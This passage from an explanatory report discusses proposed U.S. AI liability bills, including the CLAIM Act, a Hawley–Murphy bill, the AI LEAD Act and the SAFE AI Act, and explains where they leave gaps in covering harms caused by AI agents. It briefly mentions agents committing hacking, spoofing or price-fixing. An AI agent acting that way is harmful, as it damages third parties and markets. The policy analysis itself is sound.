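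Other proposals deal more directly with liability. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This bill comes closer than the others to addressing the gap that Nerantzi and Sartor identified, but its liability for hacking would not extend to spoofing or price-fixing.

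The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has separate sections on developer liability and deployer liability. It also has a section on unconscionable limits to liability, which could matter to companies that rent agents under contracts in which the developer disclaims responsibility for mistakes.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will have to start again. Hashim and colleagues regard time as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, even if it passes. The power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the next Congress passed the bill in its first month, most of it would not apply until the summer of 2028.

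The three major bills also mainly cover companies that build the most advanced models. A shop that used an ordinary model to set its prices would probably face no new duty to test the agent, insure it or install a compliance mechanism like the one Nerantzi and Sartor propose. State legislatures and industry regulators would be better placed to impose those duties. The EU's trading rules, for example, work partly because they were written for one activity whose dangers regulators already understood.
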